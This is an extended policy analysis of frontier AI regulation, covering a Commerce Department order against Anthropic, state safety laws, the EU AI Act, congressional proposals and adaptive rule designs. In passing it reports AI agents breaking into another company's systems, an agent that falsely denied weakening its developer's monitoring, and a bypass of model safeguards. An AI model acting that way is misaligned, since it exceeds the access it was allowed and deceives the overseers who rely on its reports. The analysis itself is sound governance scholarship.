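Developers can learn from the leaked letter that Commerce claims power over access to hosted models and is willing to act within days, but not how serious a bypass has to be before it acts, which is what an engineer deciding whether to delay a release would most want to know. If producing the demonstration in Amazon's report was enough for Commerce to act, several models already on the market were in the same position as Fable. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

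Developers learned much more from another incident that summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own reconstruction the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts these disclosures with the government's secrecy and adds that evaluators cannot tell whether the framework tests for this kind of escape. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a company can describe its own mistakes more freely than a government can describe a threat from foreign intelligence. But the government could have released a short account of the Fable decision once the fix was in place.

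To fill the gap, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale that uses four criteria to judge how severe a bypass is. The table applies the scale to Amazon's finding, using only what each side has made public.

| Criterion | A bypass scores high if | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability | It takes users far beyond existing tools | Low, because weaker models could do the same | High, if it enabled a working cyber weapon, as Sacks described |
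| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, because it was narrow | Not published |
| Ease of use | It needs little skill or effort | Not scored publicly | Not published |
| Ease of discovery | Attackers already know it or could easily find it | Not scored publicly | Not published |

The scale shows that they disagree mainly about the gain in ability, but it does not settle who was right. Officials could have stated their view of that gain without revealing the technique.

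The scale compares a bypass with the tools already available, so its standard loosens as models improve. A method that would have looked alarming in 2025 scores low once several companies sell models that can do as much without it. Each developer can then justify continuing by pointing to the others. A regulator using the scale would also need a fixed limit based on the damage an attacker could do.

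### What would a published rule have changed?

Mayer Brown points to a way Commerce could have written a rule quickly. The export regulations have a temporary category for newly important items that do not yet have a permanent place on the control list. In January 2020, Commerce used it for certain AI software that analyses satellite images. The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. Commerce could have controlled models with a stated level of hacking ability in the same way, once officials had worked out what that level was.

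Such a rule would have applied to every US developer and answered most of the suspicion that Anthropic was being singled out. It would also have forced officials to choose a threshold, a choice they could avoid by writing a letter to one company. A threshold low enough to cover Amazon's demonstration would, on Anthropic's evidence, have covered much older American models too. It would also have denied foreign hackers a capability they could still get from Kimi K2.7, which US export controls do not stop a Chinese company from offering. A higher threshold might have covered Mythos and left Fable on sale.

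The same restriction would have done much less damage with advance warning. Anthropic cut off Americans only because it could not identify foreigners in 90 minutes. If it had known a year earlier that Commerce might restrict foreign access to certain models, it could have built a way to verify users, and American customers could have kept their access. Its foreign employees would still have lost access unless the rule exempted them, as Commerce's second letter did for Mythos.

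Having a rule would not have revealed the bypass or settled how dangerous it was. A badly written rule could have been worse than the letter. If it had required safeguards that nobody could defeat, every frontier model would have failed, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build them. Even with a rule, officials would still have needed a way to act on unforeseen dangers.

Members of both parties pressed Kessler in July on the use of individual orders. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before raising its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as the bureau wanted. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier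 models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The exemption in the 2018 Act would have made even a published rule hard to challenge in court. That made publication more important, because it would have let Congress, competitors and outside engineers examine the threshold and tell Commerce if it was wrong. No one outside the government had that opportunity before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

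## What mix of rules and enforcement do frontier AI laws use?

Developers can read their duties under state frontier AI laws before they train a model. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require each large developer to write its own safety rules and allow the state's attorney general to sue a developer that breaks them.

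### What the three laws fix in advance

The laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

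California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using them internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

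New York's current text is *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which replaced the version signed in December. Illinois's is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Both copy the ten subjects in California's law almost word for word but differ from that law in other ways.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
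|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | Same wording as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
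| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to issue regulations | Very narrow | General, with emphasis on reporting and publication | No general power in the main provisions |

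Few events count as critical safety incidents, so the reporting deadlines are less strict than they look. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Medicare breach on those grounds, since the breach apparently injured nobody and did little damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That might include the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether it did. California's law requires developers to send these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but does not require them to tell the victims.

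Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train a frontier model and ignore these duties without risking those penalties, though it might still face a lawsuit under another law.

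### Punishing a company for breaking its own rules

The developer chooses the content of its framework, including which test results would show that a model is dangerous, which safeguards are good enough and who can approve a release. This arrangement resembles the FTC's early privacy cases, in which the agency held companies to promises they had made voluntarily, except that the state laws make the promise compulsory.

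The arrangement largely solves the fair notice problem in the crypto cases, because a company can hardly claim that it did not know about a rule it wrote. The rule can also change as quickly as the company can revise its framework, so the legislature does not have to choose a cyber test in 2025 and defend it in 2027.

The weakness is that a company can comply fully with a poor framework. Suppose two developers each test a model on 100 simulated corporate networks. The first has promised to hold back any model that breaks into more than five of them. The second has promised that a safety committee will review the results. Both models break into 40, and both companies release them. The first company has broken the law and could be fined. The second has complied if its committee met and the company reported the result honestly, even though its model is just as dangerous.

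An attorney general could argue that the second framework has too little detail to comply. The laws penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework has to describe how the company defines its danger thresholds. The words "in detail" in New York's law strengthen that argument. But a developer could meet this requirement by describing a very high threshold in great detail, so the laws are much easier to enforce against a framework that lacks detail than against one that sets weak standards.

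A company can also weaken its framework later. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could apparently relax a limit and release a model before disclosing the change. Some frameworks already allow for exceptions. Under OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Disputes over what a company's framework means are also likely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously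 for long periods, which it did not think this one could. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and a company worried about such a case would have good reason to make the next version vaguer.

The penalties would not change that calculation much. In the earlier illustration, a developer refused to spend $0.5 billion on a precaution that was worth taking for society. If a court could fine the developer $1 million per violation, it would have to find about 500 violations before the fines matched the cost of the precaution. The 2026 amendment cut New York's maximum fines to a tenth of their original levels, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

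The amendment also removed an open standard, which mattered more than the money it removed. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have used that standard against a company that had followed a poor framework perfectly. The current text has no equivalent. Davis Polk explains that the governor had approved the original bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

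Publishing the frameworks may still help in ways the penalties don't. Journalists, customers and employees can compare frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest one. A victim of an attack could also cite a framework in a negligence suit as evidence of the precautions the developer thought reasonable. None of the three laws creates a new right to sue over a breach of the framework, but they leave other legal remedies in place.

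### Auditors and insiders

An attorney general has to find out that a company broke its framework before suing, and most of the evidence is inside the company. California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report violations. Large developers in those states must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

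Illinois adds the annual audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws too, but neither California nor New York kept them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says delaying the audit until 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes. The statute also postpones the duty to write a framework until then, so throughout 2027 Illinois will require incident and transparency reports but no framework of its own.

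The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

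The audit should make it much harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework. It does less to fix a weak framework, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the law does not set a safety level. The second developer in the example could pass its audit. State officials may also learn less than the auditor, since the statute gives them access to the report "with redactions".

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a year before the Illinois duty begins, so Illinois may no longer be the first government to push developers to hire them.

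### Should companies write the rules at all?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a response to uncertainty. Acting too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets AI companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use when writing later laws. The report accepts that California needs better ways of evaluating models and more information about incidents.

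Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups signed a letter to Senate leaders rejecting the idea that companies should set the rules. The groups cited the summer's incidents and argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and independent auditors to examine the models.

The disagreement depends partly on how much officials know. In 2025 a legislature would have struggled to say which safeguards against cyberattacks worked, so asking each company to explain its own was a sensible start. But officials can recognise an unacceptable framework without knowing which safeguard is best. They could require every framework to include a measurable limit and a stated response when a model exceeds it, and require companies to announce any weaker limit before using it. Developers would still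 choose their own tests but would have less reason to be vague.

California's verification is also more limited than the report's title suggests. Officials receive reports, but the law gives them no express power to inspect a model or test the company's claims themselves. When a company does not report a problem, the state mostly depends on whistleblowers, journalists and ordinary investigative powers to find it.

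### Who can change the state laws?

In California, only the legislature can change who the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would cover it and whether outsiders could verify this. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations, but only to let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law or guidance document.

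New York gave more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office may adopt any regulations needed to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably ask for a detailed account of what a company changed after an incident, but it probably could not ban a model or set a maximum score on a cyber test, because either would add a safety standard that the legislature left out. The office will recommend changes to the law each year from 2028.

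In Illinois, the emergency management agency can designate equivalent federal requirements on its website and, from 2029, will recommend amendments, but the Act's main provisions give it no general power to write regulations. New York therefore has more room to respond if companies publish frameworks that are too vague to check, although Illinois has the strongest compliance checks.

There is little enforcement history so far. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties only since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so neither state can punish violations yet. Illinois will not require developers to have a framework until 2028, so it cannot penalise them for departing from one before then. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. It will be anonymised and will combine information from different companies,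 so it may show how many incidents officials reviewed but not which framework failed.

### The European Union's duties and code

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses frameworks but makes them subordinate to a broader legal duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and follow EU copyright law. A provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

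These duties are mostly open standards. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to do so in some other adequate way.

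Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework and decides what level of risk it will accept, much as in California, but the code restricts its choices more. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally use independent outside evaluators and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model is released. Deadlines for initial incident reports run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

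The developer whose committee approved a dangerous model would be in a weaker position in Europe. It could prove it had followed its framework, but the Commission could reply that the framework had not adequately reduced the risk. The company's own rules are evidence of compliance with the Act, but they do not replace the duty to mitigate risk.

The Commission also has stronger remedies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, three times the cost of the precaution in the earlier illustration. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to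 bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other duties, such as those for high-risk AI systems, and would not have changed these dates for general-purpose models.

The Commission makes some decisions case by case. It can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute fell below the threshold, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be designated. The Commission can also change the threshold, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. California's officials can only recommend such a change.

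Because of this flexibility, a company may not know what the Commission will consider adequate. The code reduces that uncertainty for signatories, since it would be awkward for the Commission to punish a company for carefully following a document the Commission had endorsed. Companies that did not sign have less protection. Developers would learn much more about the standard from the first serious dispute over a framework's quality than from the Act, but one of them would have to go through that dispute.

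### The three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in the requirements a developer must meet before releasing a model.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would bring in outside expertise to evaluate models, but would have no federal safety level to judge them against. According to Ripon Advance, the original bill, introduced in July, sought uniform national standards on transparency, audits and incident reporting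 to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require officials to approve each model before release, with independent organisations again doing much of the checking. If officials are slow or undecided, the model stays off the market, whereas a regulator that can only block models has to act before release to stop one. MONITOR therefore gives more protection against unfamiliar dangers, but a short-staffed regulator could delay harmless models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, it would at least give developers a written statute, which they lack now.

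The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines binding standards, decisions on individual models and liability. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A weak safety framework would not satisfy these standards, but frameworks are still mandatory. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists them among the draft's requirements, along with incident reports.

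Even the draft's most ambitious provision uses this device. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them, and then keep to those limits. The center could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. How strict the growth limits were would depend on whether the center could reject a company's proposed numbers.

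The draft's liability for unintended actions fits cases where an agent breaks into another company's systems on its own. It may not fit cases where a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, since the model would be doing what its user intended. The hospital might still have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and face the problems of proof that Shavell's analysis would predict.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its duties would start in July 2028 because of the 18-month delay, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For well over a year, the government could halt a model before finishing the standards for judging models. Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and limited to serious and immediate danger, and the sponsors promise due process. The final text would need to say what evidence the secretary must give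 the company and how quickly the company could challenge an order. Otherwise, the first emergency could look much like Anthropic's 90 minutes in June.

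## Can rules be designed to change as evidence comes in?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about what an agency should do when companies are already selling a new technology and nobody knows enough to write a good rule. Officials would face that problem in the first months of the SAFE AI Act.

### Threats or temporary rules?

One answer is for agencies to use threats. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended using warning letters, speeches and private meetings to tell companies how to behave, even if the warnings themselves were not enforceable. Wu thought that a rule written early would lock in the law for a long time based on poor information, while doing nothing would give up public oversight just as the industry was taking shape. The argument applies only to rapidly changing industries, and Wu accepted that threats are much harder to justify once an industry has settled down.

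Wu's examples include a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chair of the FCC, told internet providers to let customers use the applications they wanted. The FCC soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company agreed to stop and paid $15,000. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, finds this alarming. The FCC had never turned the speech into a rule, Madison River admitted no wrongdoing, and courts later held that the agency lacked the power to impose policies of this kind.

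Brito also thinks Wu offers a false choice between a rule and inaction, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it later. That is true, but an inquiry does not stop anyone from doing harm while it lasts. Brito's point about knowledge is harder to answer, because officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to make a sensible threat. Companies can rarely test a threat in court, since courts normally review only an agency's final decisions.

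Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about the Commerce Department's "tools" for limiting models was a threat in Wu's sense. It was quick and committed the government to nothing, which are advantages Wu describes. But developers could tell from it only that they were expected to cooperate, not what a safe model was.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that when an agency relies on threats, its cautious first position can harden into a weak default, and that agencies often need a tragedy to make them reconsider. The FDA, for example, set out its approach to medical software in a draft policy in the late 1980s, never made it final, and did not withdraw it until 2005, though computers had changed completely by then. An agency worried about acting too early could instead write a binding rule and limit how long it lasts. If it does start with threats, it should soon replace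 them with something enforceable.

Cortez's model for replacing threats with binding rules was the FCC, which later turned Powell's principles into regulations. But a court struck down most of those regulations in 2014. The FCC wrote new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court set them aside in January 2025. The example now shows that replacing a threat with a rule does not settle much if the agency's legal power is in doubt.

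Even so, Cortez has the better argument for AI, because the politics change along with the technology while agencies wait. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) points out that no powerful coalition opposed regulation of fracking or e-cigarettes before they became widespread, and that once they had, strict rules might no longer be possible even if the evidence came to justify them. It adds that ordinary rulemaking requires agencies to provide a lot of evidence early, when they have the least. A temporary rule would reduce that problem only if Congress or the courts let agencies support it with weaker evidence than a permanent rule requires.

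### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless officials act to keep it. *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends such clauses for technologies that change fast enough to make laws obsolete. It also recommends sunrise clauses, which delay a duty until the technology is ready for it. Illinois's delayed audit requirement works much the same way.

The Niskanen Center, a think tank, would require rules on emerging technologies to include sunset clauses of no more than two years. That would fit badly with the pace of ordinary US rulemaking. If an agency began work on a replacement the day its first rule took effect, and took five and a half years, the EPA's average, it would have no rule in force for three and a half years. To avoid that gap, the agency would be tempted to renew the old rule without examining it.

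A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while officials reconsider it. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University use the term adaptive regulation for policies that an agency designs from the start to be revised as it learns more. The agency decides in advance what data to collect and when to review them. It can then decide whether to change the rule, or let a formula written into the rule adjust the requirements automatically.

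Reviews usually fail because officials miss the date. Congress told the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, but the agency set its ozone limit in 1979 and didn't tighten it until 1997. An expiry date puts much more pressure on officials, because they lose the rule if they do nothing. The choice between a review date and an expiry date should depend on who can better withstand a delay. A rule should stay in force until officials replace it if a lapse could let a developer release a model that attacks hospitals, but it should expire if the main danger is an outdated paperwork duty.

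### A general duty with a safe harbour

A legislature can also impose a broad duty, such as reasonable care against cyberattacks, and add a safe harbour, which treats a company as having met the duty if it follows a listed practice. Cautious companies can follow the list, while others can try something better and defend their choice if the agency objects. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories some of this protection.

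When a listed practice stops working, following it still protects companies from penalties, so they have little reason to abandon it. A company that switches to a better test takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

An outdated safe harbour does less damage if it protects companies only from the regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and strongly agrees. Under that approach, a developer that ran an obsolete test could escape a fine, but if the developer had failed to take reasonable care, it would still have to compensate a hospital for harm. This is close to Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together, though it gives companies less certainty than they would like.

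### Thresholds that an agency can change

A law can let an agency set a numerical threshold so that the legislature does not have to amend the law whenever the number needs to change, but the agency may struggle to keep the threshold current. Suppose better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If the agency set its threshold at 10^26 today and took two years to revise it, the threshold would by then be about nine times too high for that ability.

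A faster agency would still have to measure the right thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. After the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A lower threshold might have covered o1-mini, along with many weaker models, but no training threshold can account for the computing power that customers use later.

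The agency would also have to keep deciding which calculations to count. Developers restart failed training runs from an earlier point, for example, and use one model to generate training data for another. If the agency counts too little of this work, companies can keep their models just under the limit. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would remove the need for counting, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that developers would then avoid looking for those abilities.

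### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets chosen companies try a product under supervision, usually with a limited number of customers and some rules relaxed. This lets the regulator see how the product works in real use before it writes a general rule. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join one for AI.

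Small trials work best when they can do only small harm. A payments app with 500 customers can lose only a limited amount of money, and the regulator can make the company repay it. But a frontier model with 500 users could still help one of them attack a power grid. Small trials can also mislead officials, because 500 volunteers will not try everything that millions of users and determined criminals would.

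The FDA ran a regulatory sandbox for medical software, starting in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez describes the agency's wider plan to shift its scrutiny from products to companies and from before sale to afterwards. A company with a good record on quality would be able to bring software to market with less review. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it would need new legislation to use the approach fully. An agency can therefore find a promising method through a sandbox but lack the legal power to adopt it.

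### Reviews after an incident

If agencies often wait for a tragedy before they reconsider a policy, a legislature can require them to reconsider after a less serious incident. Aviation has a version of this requirement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not write safety rules. When it sends the Transportation Department a recommendation, the department has 90 days to reply and must give reasons if it refuses. Separating investigation from rulemaking helps because the officials who wrote a rule may be slow to find fault with it.

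Incident reviews may lead officials to fix the last accident and miss the next one. For AI, the definition of an incident could matter more. OpenAI's Medicare breach probably would not have triggered a review tied to the American states' definition of a critical safety incident. A break-in by an AI agent should trigger a review even if nobody suffers serious harm.

### From principles to precise rules

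Several proposals combine these devices for frontier AI. In 2024, Jonas Schuett and four co-authors suggested starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and having a regulator closely supervise how each developer applied them. They reasoned that the risks were poorly understood, safety practices were new, and developers were best placed to improve those practices. The regulator would quickly hire experts and, as it learned which practices worked, would probably replace many of the principles with specific rules.

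This follows Kaplow's logic, since it delays writing precise rules until somebody knows what they should say. The main objection is that nothing forces the second stage to happen. Companies get used to principles they can interpret for themselves, and an understaffed regulator may prefer vague duties to a fight over precise ones. Cortez's history of FDA software policy is a warning about this. A statute could require the regulator, by a set date, to issue a precise rule on a danger or publish its reasons for not doing so.

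### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the developer. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, which rarely happens to a drug that has left the factory.

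Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to other software, so a duty that applies to each "new model" can lead to arguments about what counts as new. A law that applies to the company could avoid these arguments by requiring the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before any decision likely to make its systems much more capable. The law could also cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as poor protection of research secrets or a saboteur on the staff.

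A spending test would also cover the well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which the main penalties in the state laws miss.

Evasion is manageable. A company might split its research among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic, and there are few frontier developers to watch. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities spread to companies below the threshold. If the cost of reaching a given ability also fell to a third each year, a competitor could match $1 billion of research for about $110 million two years later, and the law would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They recommend strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack, which seems necessary under any of these designs.

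### Licensed private overseers

Governments might also license private organisations to do much of the oversight. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in which the government sets the results it wants and developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could update them without notice and comment. Dean Ball has separately proposed voluntary certification that would protect developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

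In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan that relied on outside evaluators. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while Anthropic proposed testing like that for aircraft, with a government able to block or reverse a deployment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding. The Institute says most of the institutions needed for OpenAI's plan do not exist yet.

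The main objection to private oversight is that overseers need developers as customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. A developer that can choose its overseer will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The government could assign overseers at random, pay them from a levy on all developers and withdraw the licence of any overseer that missed obvious dangers. But that requires officials who can judge an overseer's work, so private oversight reduces the government's need for expertise less than it seems to.

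### Amodei's tests and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that combined several of these ideas. As described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and evaluators working inside each company would check its safety practices. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. It would do so through a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions, a safeguard Anthropic had good reason to want after the June letter.

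The proposal also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this period substantially. The aim is to stop models from building their successors without human understanding.

Two writers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think Amodei relies too much on judging models individually. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so weak. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on developers to prove to auditors that each model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a very capable model, so auditors would face heavy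 pressure to approve weak cases and could easily favour one company over another.

Westover would prefer fixed limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Officials can check a model's age much more easily than a safety argument, and an age limit gives them less room for favouritism. But it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and it doesn't stop a criminal from using a new model on the day of its release.

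Amodei's waiting period has a precise length, but it applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, a standard that is open to interpretation. A developer could make ten modest improvements and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, and still expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the agency's power to lengthen the wait matters more than its initial length.

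Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### One duty drafted three ways

The duty to test for dangerous cyber abilities shows how these choices work in practice. Suppose ten frontier models come out in a year, five before 1 July and five after. The best available method, Test A, gives a single AI agent an hour to break into each of 100 simulated company networks. In July, developers start running their models as teams of agents that work for days. A model can now do badly on Test A and still be able to break into a hospital's network, so the test no longer rules out the danger.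 Two models with this ability are due for release, one on 15 August and the other on 25 October.

The duty might be written as a precise rule: "A developer must run Test A before releasing a frontier model and may not release a model that breaks into more than 20 networks."

Written as an open standard, the rule might read: "A developer must take reasonable steps before release to find out whether a model could help people break into computers, and may not release one that creates an unreasonable risk."

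A combined design could begin with the open standard and add four clauses:

1. A developer whose model stays within the limit on the test currently listed by the agency has met the duty, unless the developer has reason to know that the test misses a danger. A model that exceeds the limit needs the agency's permission.
2. A listing expires after nine months unless the agency publishes evidence that the test still works.
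3. A break-in by an AI agent, or credible evidence that the test has failed, starts a review. The agency has 14 days to keep the test or suspend it.
4. The agency may list a new test after taking comments for two weeks.

| Event | Precise rule | Open standard | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: a model can break into 35 of the networks | The developer has to hold it back | The developer holds it back if it chose a good test | The developer needs permission to release it |
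| July: Test A becomes useless | The duty stays the same | Careful developers change their tests | An evaluator reports the problem on 20 July, and the agency suspends Test A on 3 August |
| 15 August: the first dangerous model is ready | Release is legal | The result depends on how careful the developer is | The result depends on how careful the developer is |
| 25 October: the second dangerous model is ready | Release is legal | The result still depends on the developer | The model fails Test B, which the agency listed on 15 September |
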